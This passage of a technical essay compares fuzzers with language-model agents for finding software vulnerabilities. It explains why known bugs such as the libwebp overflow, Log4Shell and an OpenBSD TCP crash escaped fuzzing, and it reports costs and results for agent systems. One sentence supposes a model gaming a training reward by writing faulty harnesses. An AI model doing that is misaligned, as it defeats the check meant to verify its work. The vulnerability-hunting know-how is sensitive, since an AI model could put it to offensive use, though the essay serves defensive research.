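The fuzzer finds most of its bugs within weeks and almost none after that. In general, the total number of bugs found levels off if α is above 1 and keeps growing if α is below 1. Böhme and Falk's first law is the case where α is exactly 1, and each tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of bugs. With an α of 0.4, doubling the effort eventually finds about 50 percent more bugs, so the effort needed to find the next bug rises much more slowly than with an α of 1.

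In Lohn and Jackson's fourth scenario, an AI system searches as people do but ten times as fast. It makes ten times as many attempts but finds only about four times as many vulnerabilities, because later attempts are less productive. The faster system may find more vulnerabilities at first, but the more creative system eventually overtakes it.

The figure for people comes from bug bounties, where a changing crowd uses many different methods and companies often update the software during the bounty. The slow decline may therefore come from repeated fresh starts, so it is weak evidence of how long one creative searcher could keep finding bugs in unchanged code. The α of 0.04 is an assumption about a future system, not a measurement. The fuzzing figures come from tools without coverage feedback, so they understate what newer fuzzers can do.

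### New curves and the price of the next bug

The laws describe one search method on fixed code, and changing the method or the code can make bugs easy to find again. In OSS-Fuzz, recent code changes introduced most of the new bugs, and new harnesses exposed vulnerabilities in projects it was already fuzzing. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, Cornelius Aschermann, one of REDQUEEN's developers, replied that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the work of finding it by orders of magnitude. REDQUEEN's method of copying an expected value from the running program into the input is an extreme case. Language-model agents, which can read the code before choosing an input, are another new method.

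Microsoft's analysis makes the same point about fuzzers in general. It describes a sophisticated fuzzer that has run for millions of iterations and seems to have found all of a product's bugs, until someone writes a new fuzzer in five lines of Python and finds many more. It concludes that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. This conclusion is based on experience, not a controlled comparison.

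Sometimes the curve turns upward without any outside change. In Böhme and Falk's experiments, AFL's coverage of the library libxml2 rose unexpectedly, so they let the fuzzer run for 90 days. The results followed one straight line and then another, and extending the first would have predicted the second poorly.

A software maker still has to decide when to stop paying for more runs. Microsoft's rule is to continue until the cost of finding and handling the next bug exceeds the cost of responding to a vulnerability multiplied by the chance that someone else finds or exploits it. In *Raise or Check?* (October 2026), Kato, Shirai and colleagues tried to predict when extra fuzzing is worth the cost. They studied 968 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 15 C and C++ projects, along with 15,210 days of code changes and coverage data. Developers had introduced the vulnerabilities on 347 of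 those days.

Their model flagged about two-thirds of the 347 days, but only 6 percent of its warnings were correct. The most useful clue was the share of newly changed lines that the fuzzers had run. The researchers then simulated five ways of assigning extra sessions to the flagged days, where one session is a project's normal fuzzing for a day. Three of them show the tradeoff:

| Extra sessions on a flagged day | Total sessions | Vulnerabilities found | Sessions per vulnerability |
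|---|---|---|---|
| A number predicted from the size of the code change | 11,084 | 121 | 91.60 |
| The median that past vulnerabilities had needed | 35,925 | 209 | 171.89 |
| A random number from the middle half of past cases | 188,985 | 278 | 679.80 |

The first method needed the fewest sessions per vulnerability, but it found only 121 of the 968. The number of sessions needed for each additional vulnerability rises more steeply than the averages suggest. Moving from the first method to the second finds 88 more vulnerabilities at about 280 sessions each, and moving from the second to the third finds another 69 at more than 2,200 sessions each.

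Kato and colleagues did not run these extra sessions. They counted a vulnerability as found if a method assigned at least as many sessions as the number of days OSS-Fuzz had taken to find it. Some of those days may have passed before there was a harness that could find the bug, in which case more sessions would not have helped. About 16 percent of the vulnerabilities were found on the day developers introduced them, so the coverage data for that day may include the runs that exposed them, which would make the model look better than it is.

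OSS-Fuzz eventually found all 968 vulnerabilities, so the extra sessions would only have found them sooner. Finding them sooner could still be valuable. Keller and colleagues, whom Kato and colleagues cite, found that the median OSS-Fuzz bug was in the code for 324 days before developers fixed it.

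## Which vulnerabilities fuzzing missed, and why

More computing time only helps if the fuzzer's setup is capable of finding the bug. Some vulnerabilities stayed in heavily fuzzed code for ten or twenty years. Once someone has an input that triggers such a bug, running it through the existing harnesses can show why fuzzing missed it. If a sanitizer stops the program, the harness and the verifier were adequate, but the search never produced that input. If no harness can get the input to the faulty code, the harnesses were inadequate. If the faulty code runs and nothing reports an error, the verifier failed to detect the bug.

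| What the vulnerability needs or does | What failed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs many exact values at once | Search | libwebp, an image library |
| Needs a count far above normal | Search | FFmpeg, the video library |
| Needs one particular number in code that has already run | Search | Division by zero in a web server |
| Needs an unusual network state | Search or harness | OpenBSD, an operating system |
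| Needs gigabytes of input or hours of running time | Search, because of limits on each run | libxml2 and Poppler |
| Needs a call that no harness makes | Harness | NSS, an encryption library |
| Does something dangerous without a memory error | Verifier | Log4Shell, in a logging library |
| Accepts something it should reject | Verifier | A forged certificate |

### Inputs the search never produced

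In September 2023, Google fixed an overflow in libwebp (CVE-2023-4863), the library that Chrome and many other programs use to display WebP images. Attackers were already exploiting it. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* argues that it was probably used in a spyware attack on the iPhone of someone working for a civil society organization in Washington.

Lossless WebP images use Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. To read the codes, libwebp builds five lookup tables from descriptions in the file. It reserved one block of memory for all five, sized for the largest tables that valid descriptions could produce. But it wrote each table before it had finished checking the description. If the first four tables were valid and as large as possible, an invalid description could make the fifth run past the end of the block. In one example, the block held 2,954 entries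 and the first four tables took up 2,544, leaving 410 for a fifth table that needed 414.

OSS-Fuzz had covered libwebp's Huffman code extensively but missed the bug, because one wrong bit in an image's Huffman table descriptions makes libwebp reject the image before the bug is triggered. After the fix, Google released a fuzzer specifically for the Huffman code. Isosceles ran it for a while on the vulnerable version, and it did not find the bug either.

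In SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, an AFL++ developer describes a more determined attempt. He ran differently configured copies of AFL++ in parallel, including some with comparison logging, split comparisons and context-sensitive coverage. After three days they had found nothing. An earlier version of the article had reported success, but only because the starting inputs mistakenly included a partly corrupted file. Even with a starting file that contained two-thirds of the required tables, AFL++ needed about 40 hours to succeed.

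SRLabs estimates that the fuzzer would have to guess about 20 bytes without any feedback, which means about 10^48 possible values. Isosceles found that many different inputs cause the overflow, so a fuzzer would need fewer guesses than that. But even if 10^24 of those values worked, a fuzzer making 1,000 guesses a second would need tens of trillions of years to find one.

AFL++ may have had less guidance in the three-day experiment than in an ordinary run, because SRLabs saved time by limiting coverage feedback to functions on the way to the crash, and the published list omits the function that builds the tables. In a second, more convincing test, SRLabs gave the triggering file to libwebp's seven existing harnesses, and two of them stopped with an AddressSanitizer error. Those two harnesses could reach the bug and AddressSanitizer could detect it, so fuzzing missed the bug because the search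 had not produced a file that triggered it.

FFmpeg's bug needed a very large count instead of exact bytes. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and each slice into small blocks of pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edge between two blocks, it sometimes looks at a neighboring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. In simplified form:

```c
uint16_t owner[BLOCKS];     /* 65535 means "no slice yet" */
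int slice;                  /* number of the current slice */

if (owner[left] == slice)   /* same slice, so use the neighbor */
    smooth(left);
```

Normal video has a handful of slices per frame. Slices are numbered from 0, so in a frame with 65,536 of them the last is number 65,535, which is also the marker for "no slice yet". FFmpeg then treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbor and writes outside the buffer. Carlini and colleagues, whose language model found the bug, date the marker to 2003 and say a 2010 rewrite turned the mistake into a vulnerability.

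AddressSanitizer detects this write, but coverage feedback does little to help a fuzzer reach it. Each extra slice runs the same code, and AFL puts all counts of 128 or more in one bucket, so its coverage feedback doesn't favor a frame with 60,000 slices over one with 200. Comparison logging doesn't help much either. It would record 65535 next to the current slice number, but FFmpeg counts the slices itself, so the file contains no slice number to replace. Carlini and colleagues say that every fuzzer missed the bug, though they do not report replaying the file through FFmpeg's harnesses. A limit on input size may have contributed to the miss.

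A tester could run every line of GitHub's web server function and still miss a division by zero that only the number 4,312 triggers. The Clang compiler can record the values used in divisions, and libFuzzer can use them as feedback. GitHub's researcher says this would work here. So whether a fuzzer misses this bug depends partly on which kinds of feedback the tester has turned on.

### A number both before and after

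Carlini and colleagues' model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses for reliable delivery. A TCP option called selective acknowledgment, or SACK, lets the receiving computer report which ranges of bytes have arrived. The sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges that the receiver has not yet confirmed. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start.

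TCP numbers its bytes with 32-bit numbers that wrap around to zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD's code decides which of two numbers comes first by, in effect, going the shorter way around the clock. Suppose a hole begins at 1 o'clock and the highest confirmed byte is at 3 o'clock. A range that starts at 8 o'clock then counts as both before the hole, because 1 o'clock is five hours later, and after the highest confirmed byte, because 3 o'clock was five hours earlier. The programmers had assumed that no number could be both. When a range started at such a number, the code deleted the only hole on the list, tried to attach a new hole to the deleted one, and crashed the operating system.

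Even the simplest verifier would detect that crash, and the number is not especially hard to guess. The number of starting points that satisfy both comparisons equals the number of bytes between the start of the hole and the highest confirmed byte. If that distance is 10,000 bytes, a random 32-bit number falls in the right range about once in 430,000 tries. The setup is probably harder, because the fuzzer needs an open connection with exactly one hole, though a harness could create that state. Carlini and colleagues do not say whether anyone had fuzzed this code, so fuzzing may have missed the bug because there was no harness, not because the search was poor.

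### Gigabytes and hours

Fuzzers depend on speed, so they limit the size of each input and the time spent running it. According to GitHub, AFL accepts inputs of up to 1 megabyte, and a typical time limit is between 1 and 10 milliseconds. An integer overflow in libxml2, which reads XML documents, needs more than 2 gigabytes of input, far above AFL's limit (CVE-2022-40303).

A bug in Poppler, the PDF library, instead takes a long time to trigger. Poppler counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion increases it wraps around to zero. Poppler can then free an object that other code is still using. Triggering the bug in a demonstration took 12 hours, more than four million times as long as a 10-millisecond fuzzing run.

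Testers can raise these limits, but a single 12-hour run would then replace millions of ordinary ones. GitHub's researcher knows of no effective fuzzing method for either kind of bug and recommends other approaches, such as reading the code. Long running times also hinder attackers, and he considers the Poppler bug too slow to exploit in practice. Shorter delays are more worrying, because many vulnerabilities take at least a few seconds to trigger, which also exceeds the usual limits.

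### The signature that no harness checked

NSS, Mozilla's encryption library, had a bug almost as simple as the one in `echo`. To verify a digital signature, NSS copied it into a 2,048-byte buffer. It checked that the signature was as long as the key required, but not that it would fit in the buffer, so a large enough key allowed a signature that overflowed the buffer.

Ormandy (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, discovered the flaw (CVE-2021-43527) and investigated why nobody had found it sooner. The original code was from 2003, and the flaw became exploitable in 2012. Developers repeated the mistake in 2017 when they added another type of signature. Mozilla (2021) rated the vulnerability critical. It affected email clients and PDF viewers that use NSS to verify signatures, including Thunderbird and Evince, but not Firefox.

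NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, and Mozilla also fuzzed it separately. The vulnerable code had good coverage, and AddressSanitizer can easily detect the overflow. But the harnesses tested each part of the library in isolation. One harness decoded the fuzzer's bytes into keys and other objects, then threw them away. It may well have produced an oversized key, but it never used one to verify a signature. Other harnesses ran the verification code, but with fixed certificates, because they were testing network messages. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage from all the harnesses into one figure, so the vulnerable code looked well tested even though no harness could send it an oversized signature.

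Ormandy also blames the fuzzers' 10,000-byte input limit. NSS has no such limit, and a server can present a certificate of almost 16.8 million bytes. But he says a few kilobytes are enough to trigger the overflow, so the limit probably did not hide this bug.

He found it with an experimental fuzzer that tracked the call stack and recombined pieces of certificates. He doubts that these techniques were necessary, and sees no reason why even rudimentary fuzzing could not have found the bug earlier. He recommended that the decoding harness call functions that use the objects it creates, and that OSS-Fuzz report coverage separately for each harness.

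An earlier flaw in the font library FreeType had a similar cause. It was also a memory overflow that attackers exploited before the developers knew about it, and FreeType had also been fuzzed heavily for months or years. Isosceles concludes that fuzzing would have found the flaw if the harnesses had better reflected how programs use the library. The gaps in GStreamer, DjVuLibre and Exiv2, described earlier, also belong in this group.

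### Log4Shell and other faults without a crash

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a vulnerability in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write log messages. Log4j treated certain text in a message as an instruction to look something up, and that text could direct it to an attacker's server. Depending on the Java version, this could leak data or let the attacker run code on the machine. Any program that logged text from strangers could be at risk, and the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices. It did not crash the program or break a memory rule, because looking things up was an intended feature.

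OSS-Fuzz was not set up to find Log4Shell. In response, Google awarded the security company Code Intelligence $25,000 to start fuzzing Log4j continuously and to extend its Java fuzzer, Jazzer, to detect lookups on remote servers (Google, 2021). *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* (Meumertzheim, 2022), a slide presentation by one of Jazzer's developers, shows that the improved fuzzer found Log4Shell in 284 seconds. The harness did little more than pass the fuzzer's text to Log4j's function for logging errors.

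Meumertzheim warns that this result benefits from hindsight. Jazzer also needed better feedback from table lookups, and it finds the flaw only when it fuzzes Log4j itself, not a program that uses Log4j. Still, the search took less than five minutes, which suggests that the main obstacles were the missing harness and the missing rule.

A bug in TinyGLTF, a library that reads 3D model files, is better evidence because nobody knew about it beforehand. TinyGLTF expanded file names with a system function that could run commands hidden in the name, so a malicious model file could take over a machine. Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) describes how OSS-Fuzz found the flaw (CVE-2022-3008) with SystemSan, a new detector for inputs that make a program run arbitrary commands. SystemSan works with programs in any language because it monitors them from outside.

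Other faults involve no obviously dangerous action. Carlini and colleagues' model found ways for outsiders to give themselves administrator rights on web applications, and flaws in encryption libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates. A program that accepts a forged certificate may run the same code as when it accepts a real one. A crash check would then detect nothing wrong, and neither would a person who didn't know that the certificate was forged. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their nearly perfect method of checking reports doesn't work for bugs of this kind either.

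### Writing down the missing rule

One remedy is to give the fuzzer more rules to check. Each method below makes the program stop on a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed, but someone first has to define what counts as a fault.

Jazzer's detectors watch calls to functions that are dangerous if an attacker controls them, such as those that start another program. Many programs start others for legitimate reasons, so Jazzer reports an error only if the command begins with the made-up name `jazze`. A real program is unlikely to use that name, so its appearance shows that the input can choose which command runs. The detectors also give the fuzzer feedback on how close it is to triggering them. By 2022, Jazzer also had detectors for insecure deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, and for injected code in directory searches and regular expressions, among others.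 Each detector covers only what its developers thought of. The 2022 version of the command detector ignored a command's arguments, so it would have missed a vulnerability that let an attacker control only those.

An assertion is a rule that a programmer writes for one particular piece of code. JsonSanitizer is a library that makes data safe to place inside a script on a web page. Its output must never contain the tag that ends a script, because the browser would treat whatever followed as part of the page, which could include an attacker's own script. In Meumertzheim's harness, the rule takes one line:

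```java
String output = JsonSanitizer.sanitize(input);
assert !output.contains("</script>");
```

With this assertion, Jazzer found an input that got the tag through (CVE-2021-23899). No general-purpose detector could have identified this text as forbidden, since most programs can output it safely.

Differential testing runs the same input through two programs that should agree and reports any difference. It suits software that can compute the same result in more than one way, such as a JavaScript engine, which can run code in an interpreter or compile it first. Testers don't have to work out the correct answer in advance, but they do have to choose two implementations and decide which differences matter. The method misses any mistake that both implementations share.

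| Method | What a person has to specify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for dangerous calls | Which functions are dangerous and what counts as misuse | Dangerous functions or kinds of misuse not on the list |
| Assertion | A condition that must always hold in this program | Faults that satisfy the condition |
| Differential testing | A second implementation and which differences to ignore | Mistakes that both implementations share |

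These methods can also catch some forged signatures. A harness could sign a message, let the fuzzer alter it, and assert that the altered message fails verification. Broken authorization is harder to catch because there is no general rule to check. Whether one user may read another's records depends on the application, so a person has to write down who is allowed to do what. If that policy is wrong or incomplete, the fuzzer's checks will be too.

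### Do fuzzers miss logic bugs by nature?

Carlini and colleagues write that fuzzers cannot easily identify logic bugs because the program never does anything easy to recognize as forbidden. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) makes a similar argument about V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Both arguments hold for fuzzers that check only for crashes and memory errors, but not for fuzzing in general, because Jazzer and SystemSan found flaws that caused neither.

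Park and Yun's own results show how loosely people use the term. Their language-model agent found 40 bugs in V8, three of them duplicates. In the main example (CVE-2026-2649), one of V8's compilers stores the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits. If an operation has 66,000 inputs, the compiler records only 464, because the count restarts at zero when it reaches 65,536. Later steps rely on the wrong number and can access memory outside a buffer. FFmpeg's bug also came from storing a large count in 16 bits.

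V8's developers had already written an assertion against this mistake, but it runs only in debug builds, which developers use for testing. A fuzzer running a debug build would have detected the bug if it had generated a program with enough branches. Park and Yun call it a logic bug, but a check that could detect it already existed, and fuzzing had not produced the input that triggers it. Several of their other bugs also set off debug assertions.

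Other bugs caused V8 to round numbers incorrectly on some processors and to depart from the JavaScript standard in several places. Detecting these bugs requires knowing the correct result, either from the standard or from a comparison with another implementation.

Park and Yun also ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours. It covered 17.85 percent of the code and found no bugs. This result is weak evidence about logic bugs, because V8's developers already run Fuzzilli and other fuzzers on it and have presumably fixed what those tools find easily. Much of the code also never ran, so the verifier may have had few chances to fail.

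A study of Java software shows more clearly what fuzzing misses even with detectors. In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 54 vulnerabilities, such as command injection and unsafe file access, from 22 projects. For each one, they had a harness that could trigger it and an input known to do so. They ran Jazzer, with its detectors, on 50 processor cores for 24 hours per harness, which would take a single core more than seven years in total.

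| Result | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Jazzer triggered the vulnerability | 8 |
| Jazzer reached the dangerous call but did not trigger the vulnerability | 21 |
| Jazzer never reached the dangerous call | 25 |

In one case, a backdoor planted in the automation server Jenkins, the dangerous code runs only if the input contains a phrase whose cryptographic hash matches a stored value. A nearly correct phrase produces a completely different hash, so the fuzzer gets no feedback that a guess is close. In other cases Jazzer reached the dangerous call but could not build the right input, such as a correctly structured XML document or a file path that got past the program's safety checks. Fleischer and colleagues attributed 18 of the 21 near misses to complex conditions like these, and only one to a function that Jazzer did not instrument for feedback.

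More computing power did not help. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, a summary of the same research, reports that a much smaller run using three cores for 12 hours also triggered eight vulnerabilities. Half the targets reached 95 percent of their final coverage within 15 minutes. When the researchers added language-model agents to Jazzer, the best version triggered 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities, with success still defined by Jazzer's detectors. The verifier was therefore not the obstacle for at least 33 of the 46 vulnerabilities that Jazzer missed on its own.

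The proportions may not hold for other software. Fleischer and colleagues planted 15 of the vulnerabilities themselves and took another 20 from a competition. They also developed the agent system, and the benchmark contains only the kinds of vulnerability the system was designed to find.

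## Language-model agents that use the same crash checks

Team Atlanta's agents helped Jazzer search, but a result still counted as a success only if it triggered Jazzer's own detectors. In many other bug-hunting agents, a language model likewise does some or all of the searching, and a sanitizer or a crash confirms the result.

### The agent loop

Carlini and colleagues used a simple version of the loop to find the FFmpeg and OpenBSD bugs. Each agent works in a container cut off from the internet, with the program and its source code inside. Its instructions amount to little more than a request to find a security vulnerability:

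```
rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a bug

for each file, starting with the highest rank:
    start a new agent and point it at this file
    repeat until the agent finds a bug or gives up:
        read the code and form a hypothesis about a bug
        write an input that should trigger it
        run the program on that input, with a sanitizer
        use the result to revise the hypothesis
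    if the agent reports a bug:
        ask a second agent whether it is real and important
```

A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' logins gets a 5. Assigning each agent a different file makes it less likely that hundreds of agents will find the same bug. The second agent filters out bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

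Suppose an agent is given the `echo` function from the first section. It can see from the code that `word` holds ten bytes and that nothing limits `n`, so it predicts that setting `n` to 20 will make the function read past the end of `word`. One run under AddressSanitizer confirms this. A fuzzer finds the same error by trying values of `n` until one sets off the sanitizer.

The fuzzer and the agent use the same crash check, but the agent chooses its input based on what the code does. This matters most when coverage feedback doesn't help guide the search. For example, the FFmpeg bug required 65,536 slices in one frame, a number that a careful reader can work out from the source code.

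An agent can also learn more from a failed run. AFL records only whether the run crashed or reached new edges or counts, while an agent can add debugging output or use a debugger to find out why the input didn't work as expected. But agents cost more to run. AFL ran about 1,500 inputs a second on libjpeg-turbo, while a single agent's attempt on OpenBSD cost up to $20 on average. An agent therefore gets far fewer tries, and if it gives up, that doesn't prove the code has no bugs, just as a clean fuzzing run doesn't.

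### Big Sleep and the search for similar bugs

Google's Big Sleep was an early success for this approach. It grew out of Project Naptime, which Google described in June 2024 as a way to measure how well language models could do offensive security work. Later that year, Big Sleep found a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in SQLite. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reports that Google's researchers then tried to find the same bug by fuzzing and failed.

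Project Zero (2024) gave its agent recent changes to SQLite's code as starting points and had it look for variants, which are bugs similar to ones that developers have already fixed. The team thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because it gave them a concrete theory: "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere".

Park and Yun built their V8 agent, AFuzz, around the same idea. It starts from old bug reports and uses four kinds of agent in turn to analyze the cause of a bug, look for other places with the same weakness, work out possible scenarios and test them. It also records the ideas it has already tried at each place in the code, since many old reports describe the same underlying mistake.

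One of the old reports, from Big Sleep, described a count too large for its 16-bit field in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. This report led AFuzz to the similar bug described earlier, in Turboshaft, a different part of V8's compiler system. A fuzzer that mutated the original test file would have been unlikely to find the second bug, because the first needed a JavaScript function with tens of thousands of variables and the second needed a program in WebAssembly, another language that browsers run. Bug reports from V8 also led AFuzz to 19 bugs, one of them a duplicate, in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari.

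AFuzz's design may matter less than the model it uses. The four-stage version found nine bugs from 100 old reports, but a single agent that divided up the work itself did about as well. Cost was a bigger constraint, and in about a month on V8, Park and Yun's budget covered only about 750 of the 3,146 reports they had collected.

### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on the same code

By 2026, Google was running Big Sleep on V8 alongside Fuzzilli, its JavaScript fuzzer. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares what the two tools reported from April to September. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually starts testing a code change within hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes, and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their results through ClusterFuzz, which files the reports.

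Which tool came out ahead depends on what one counts:

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All | 316 | 441 |
| Labeled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads in the first row partly because it initially reported many configuration and integration problems. In one case, V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not work properly. These were real bugs but had little effect on security. Counting only reports labeled as vulnerabilities removes most of them and puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

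That lead disappears in the third row, which excludes duplicates and behavior that V8's developers intended, and requires at least one code fix that refers to the report. Fuzzilli loses 79 percent of its labeled vulnerabilities at this step, and Big Sleep loses 53 percent. Groß traces one of Fuzzilli's lost reports, which ClusterFuzz filed on May 11 and closed the same day because the crash no longer occurred. It was probably a duplicate that ClusterFuzz did not recognize because its call stack was slightly different, and the fix for the other report removed the crash. No developer worked on it. The problem with stack hashes described earlier would have made Fuzzilli look almost twice as productive as Big Sleep here.

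Groß calls the final result, 37 to 45, roughly a tie. If each of the 82 vulnerabilities were equally likely to come from either tool, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than 40 percent of the time.

The tools' findings also overlapped. Groß searched the bug tracker and found a 25 percent overlap in the specific bugs reported, but he warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that a bug reported by one tool is fixed before the other can find it. He therefore ran separate experiments to test how many vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both tools could have found, which put the overlap at about 60 percent. Even the higher figure leaves a substantial share of vulnerabilities that only one approach could find, and Groß recommends that software makers use both.

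He gives no cost per bug. Google has put some work into making ClusterFuzz efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and nobody has tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible. The comparison also covers only one program, and Groß helped develop the fuzzer specifically for programs of that type. A general-purpose fuzzer might do worse against an agent.

### OSS-Fuzz projects as a test

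Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, places where outside data can enter the code. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program executes next).

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
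|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced a little more than twice as many basic crashes as the earlier models, but the larger change was at the top of the scale. The crashes show that agents can still find failures in code that OSS-Fuzz has tested. There may be fewer distinct bugs than crashes, because each project had about seven entry points on average and several may lead to the same faulty function. Mythos Preview produced no crash on more than 90 percent of the entry points, but it had only one run at each, and a second attempt might have succeeded on some.

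Carlini and colleagues also give the cost of two larger searches. They ran the agent loop on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. The runs turned up the 27-year-old network bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the network bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average was around $500 per finding, excluding the cost of review. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several vulnerabilities, including the one with the 65,536 slices.

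These totals suggest that agents can search important software for the price of a modest security review. They are less useful for estimating the cost of finding the next bug, which for fuzzers rises steeply as a search continues. A total for a thousand runs does not show whether the last hundred found as much as the first hundred.

Old bugs found by fuzzers are also useful for testing agents, because OSS-Fuzz has kept inputs that trigger them and developers have written fixes. CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2025, contains 1,507 such vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In the main version of the test, an agent receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the bug, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input must crash the vulnerable version but not the fixed one, so a crash caused by another bug usually doesn't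 count.

In the first published results, the best combination of agent and model succeeded on about 12 percent of the vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic reported about 83 percent for Mythos Preview. A difference this large mostly reflects better models, although the agents and the number of attempts can also differ between such results. The test measures whether an agent can reproduce a bug from a description, which is easier than finding one. The bugs are also public, so some may have been in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues say they turned to undiscovered vulnerabilities for this reason and because Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score on many of their benchmarks.

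The same check could provide a reward in training. A model would earn a point for writing an input that crashed the vulnerable program but not the fixed one, and no one would have to grade the answer. Comparing the two versions matters because a model rewarded for any sanitizer error could earn points by writing faulty harnesses. However, Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and that its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

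### Agents and fuzzers together

Some systems run an agent and a fuzzer side by side and pass inputs between them. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works on any C or C++ project in OSS-Fuzz.

The system first uses Fuzz Introspector to list the functions that each harness can reach. A language model then divides the code by feature. In libpng, for example, one feature is reading the chunks that make up a PNG file. Another agent examines the functions one at a time, because models that receive many functions at once tend to focus on some and overlook others. The agent describes each suspected bug by its place in the program's logic, because models often get line numbers wrong.

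A third agent discards the suspicions it classifies as definitely mistaken. For each remaining suspicion, a fourth agent writes a short program that generates test inputs, and the system runs them under a sanitizer. After several failures, the fourth agent can request a record of which functions ran. Meanwhile, a fuzzer mutates the failed inputs in case one was close to triggering the bug. A second fuzzer runs in the background throughout, starting from inputs that a model wrote for each feature.

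Sheng and colleagues tested FuzzingBrain V2 on 40 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's 2025 contest for automated bug finding and repair. It found 36, compared with 29 for Team Atlanta, which won the contest. But the researchers gave FuzzingBrain V2 the harness and sanitizer that could expose each bug, whereas the contest teams had to search many combinations. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, is a fairer comparison because it received the same information. It found 26, with up to two hours of human guidance on each vulnerability.

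The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Found (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 |
| Without the agent that discards mistaken suspicions | 30 |
| Without dividing the code by feature | 29 |
| Without tools that show what happened during a run | 28 |
| Without the fuzzer that tests and mutates the agent's inputs | 19 |

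The background fuzzer was the first to trigger 21 of the 36 vulnerabilities, but removing it reduced the total by only one. The agents could find nearly all of those bugs without it, but they took longer. The average time for a successful search rose from 12 to 24 minutes when the system examined a code change, and from 18 to 31 minutes when it examined a whole program.

Feedback from running the program was more important for the difficult bugs. Sheng and colleagues classed 12 of the 40 bugs as hard. The complete system found nine of these, and the version without the tools that show what happened during a run found one. The last row reflects more than the loss of mutation, because removing that fuzzer also removed the system's way of testing the agent's own inputs.

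One of the hard bugs involved leap seconds, the extra seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to a day. A program looked up the seconds value of a timestamp in a table with 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59. A leap second has the number 60, so the lookup read past the end. However, the program accepted a value of 60 only for certain leap seconds that had occurred. Once the agent learned that its inputs were not reaching the faulty function, it tried historical leap seconds until one worked. It took 127 attempts. A fuzzer would have had to generate one of those dates by chance.

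The contest tests cost $1,786 in total. The four unsuccessful searches cost between $119 and $379 each, while successful searches averaged about $19 for code changes and about $35 for whole programs. The system is built on the assumption that one input triggers one bug, so it missed a vulnerability that needed several inputs at once. In another case, it stopped early after finding a similar bug that was easier to reach.

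FuzzingBrain V2 has also found 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 projects, on a budget of about $200 per project. Maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23 by the time of the paper. One of the 41 was a buffer overflow in a library that converts text between Unicode formats. The existing OSS-Fuzz harness called a function that always reserved enough memory for the result, but the bug was in a related function that writes to a buffer the caller supplies. FuzzingBrain V2 wrote a harness with very small buffers and found the overflow within 12 minutes.

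Team Atlanta's system for Java, Gondar, concentrates on dangerous calls, such as those that run a command or query a database. A conventional code scanner lists thousands of these calls. Simple filters and an agent reduce the list to a few hundred while keeping over 96 percent of the calls that an attacker could exploit. One agent then writes inputs that reach each call, and another tries to modify those inputs so that they set off Jazzer's detectors. Jazzer runs at the same time and exchanges inputs with the agents.

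Seven of the 54 vulnerabilities in Team Atlanta's benchmark were exposed only by this exchange. For example, in Apache ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, an archive could contain file names that made the program write outside the intended folder. The agent built archives that came close to triggering this flaw, and Jazzer's mutations produced one that did.

Team Atlanta also compared costs with different language models:

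| System | Vulnerabilities triggered (of 54) | Total cost | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, on 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Gondar with one of three leading models | 37 to 41 | about $2,400 to $3,100 | $66 to $74 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $7 |

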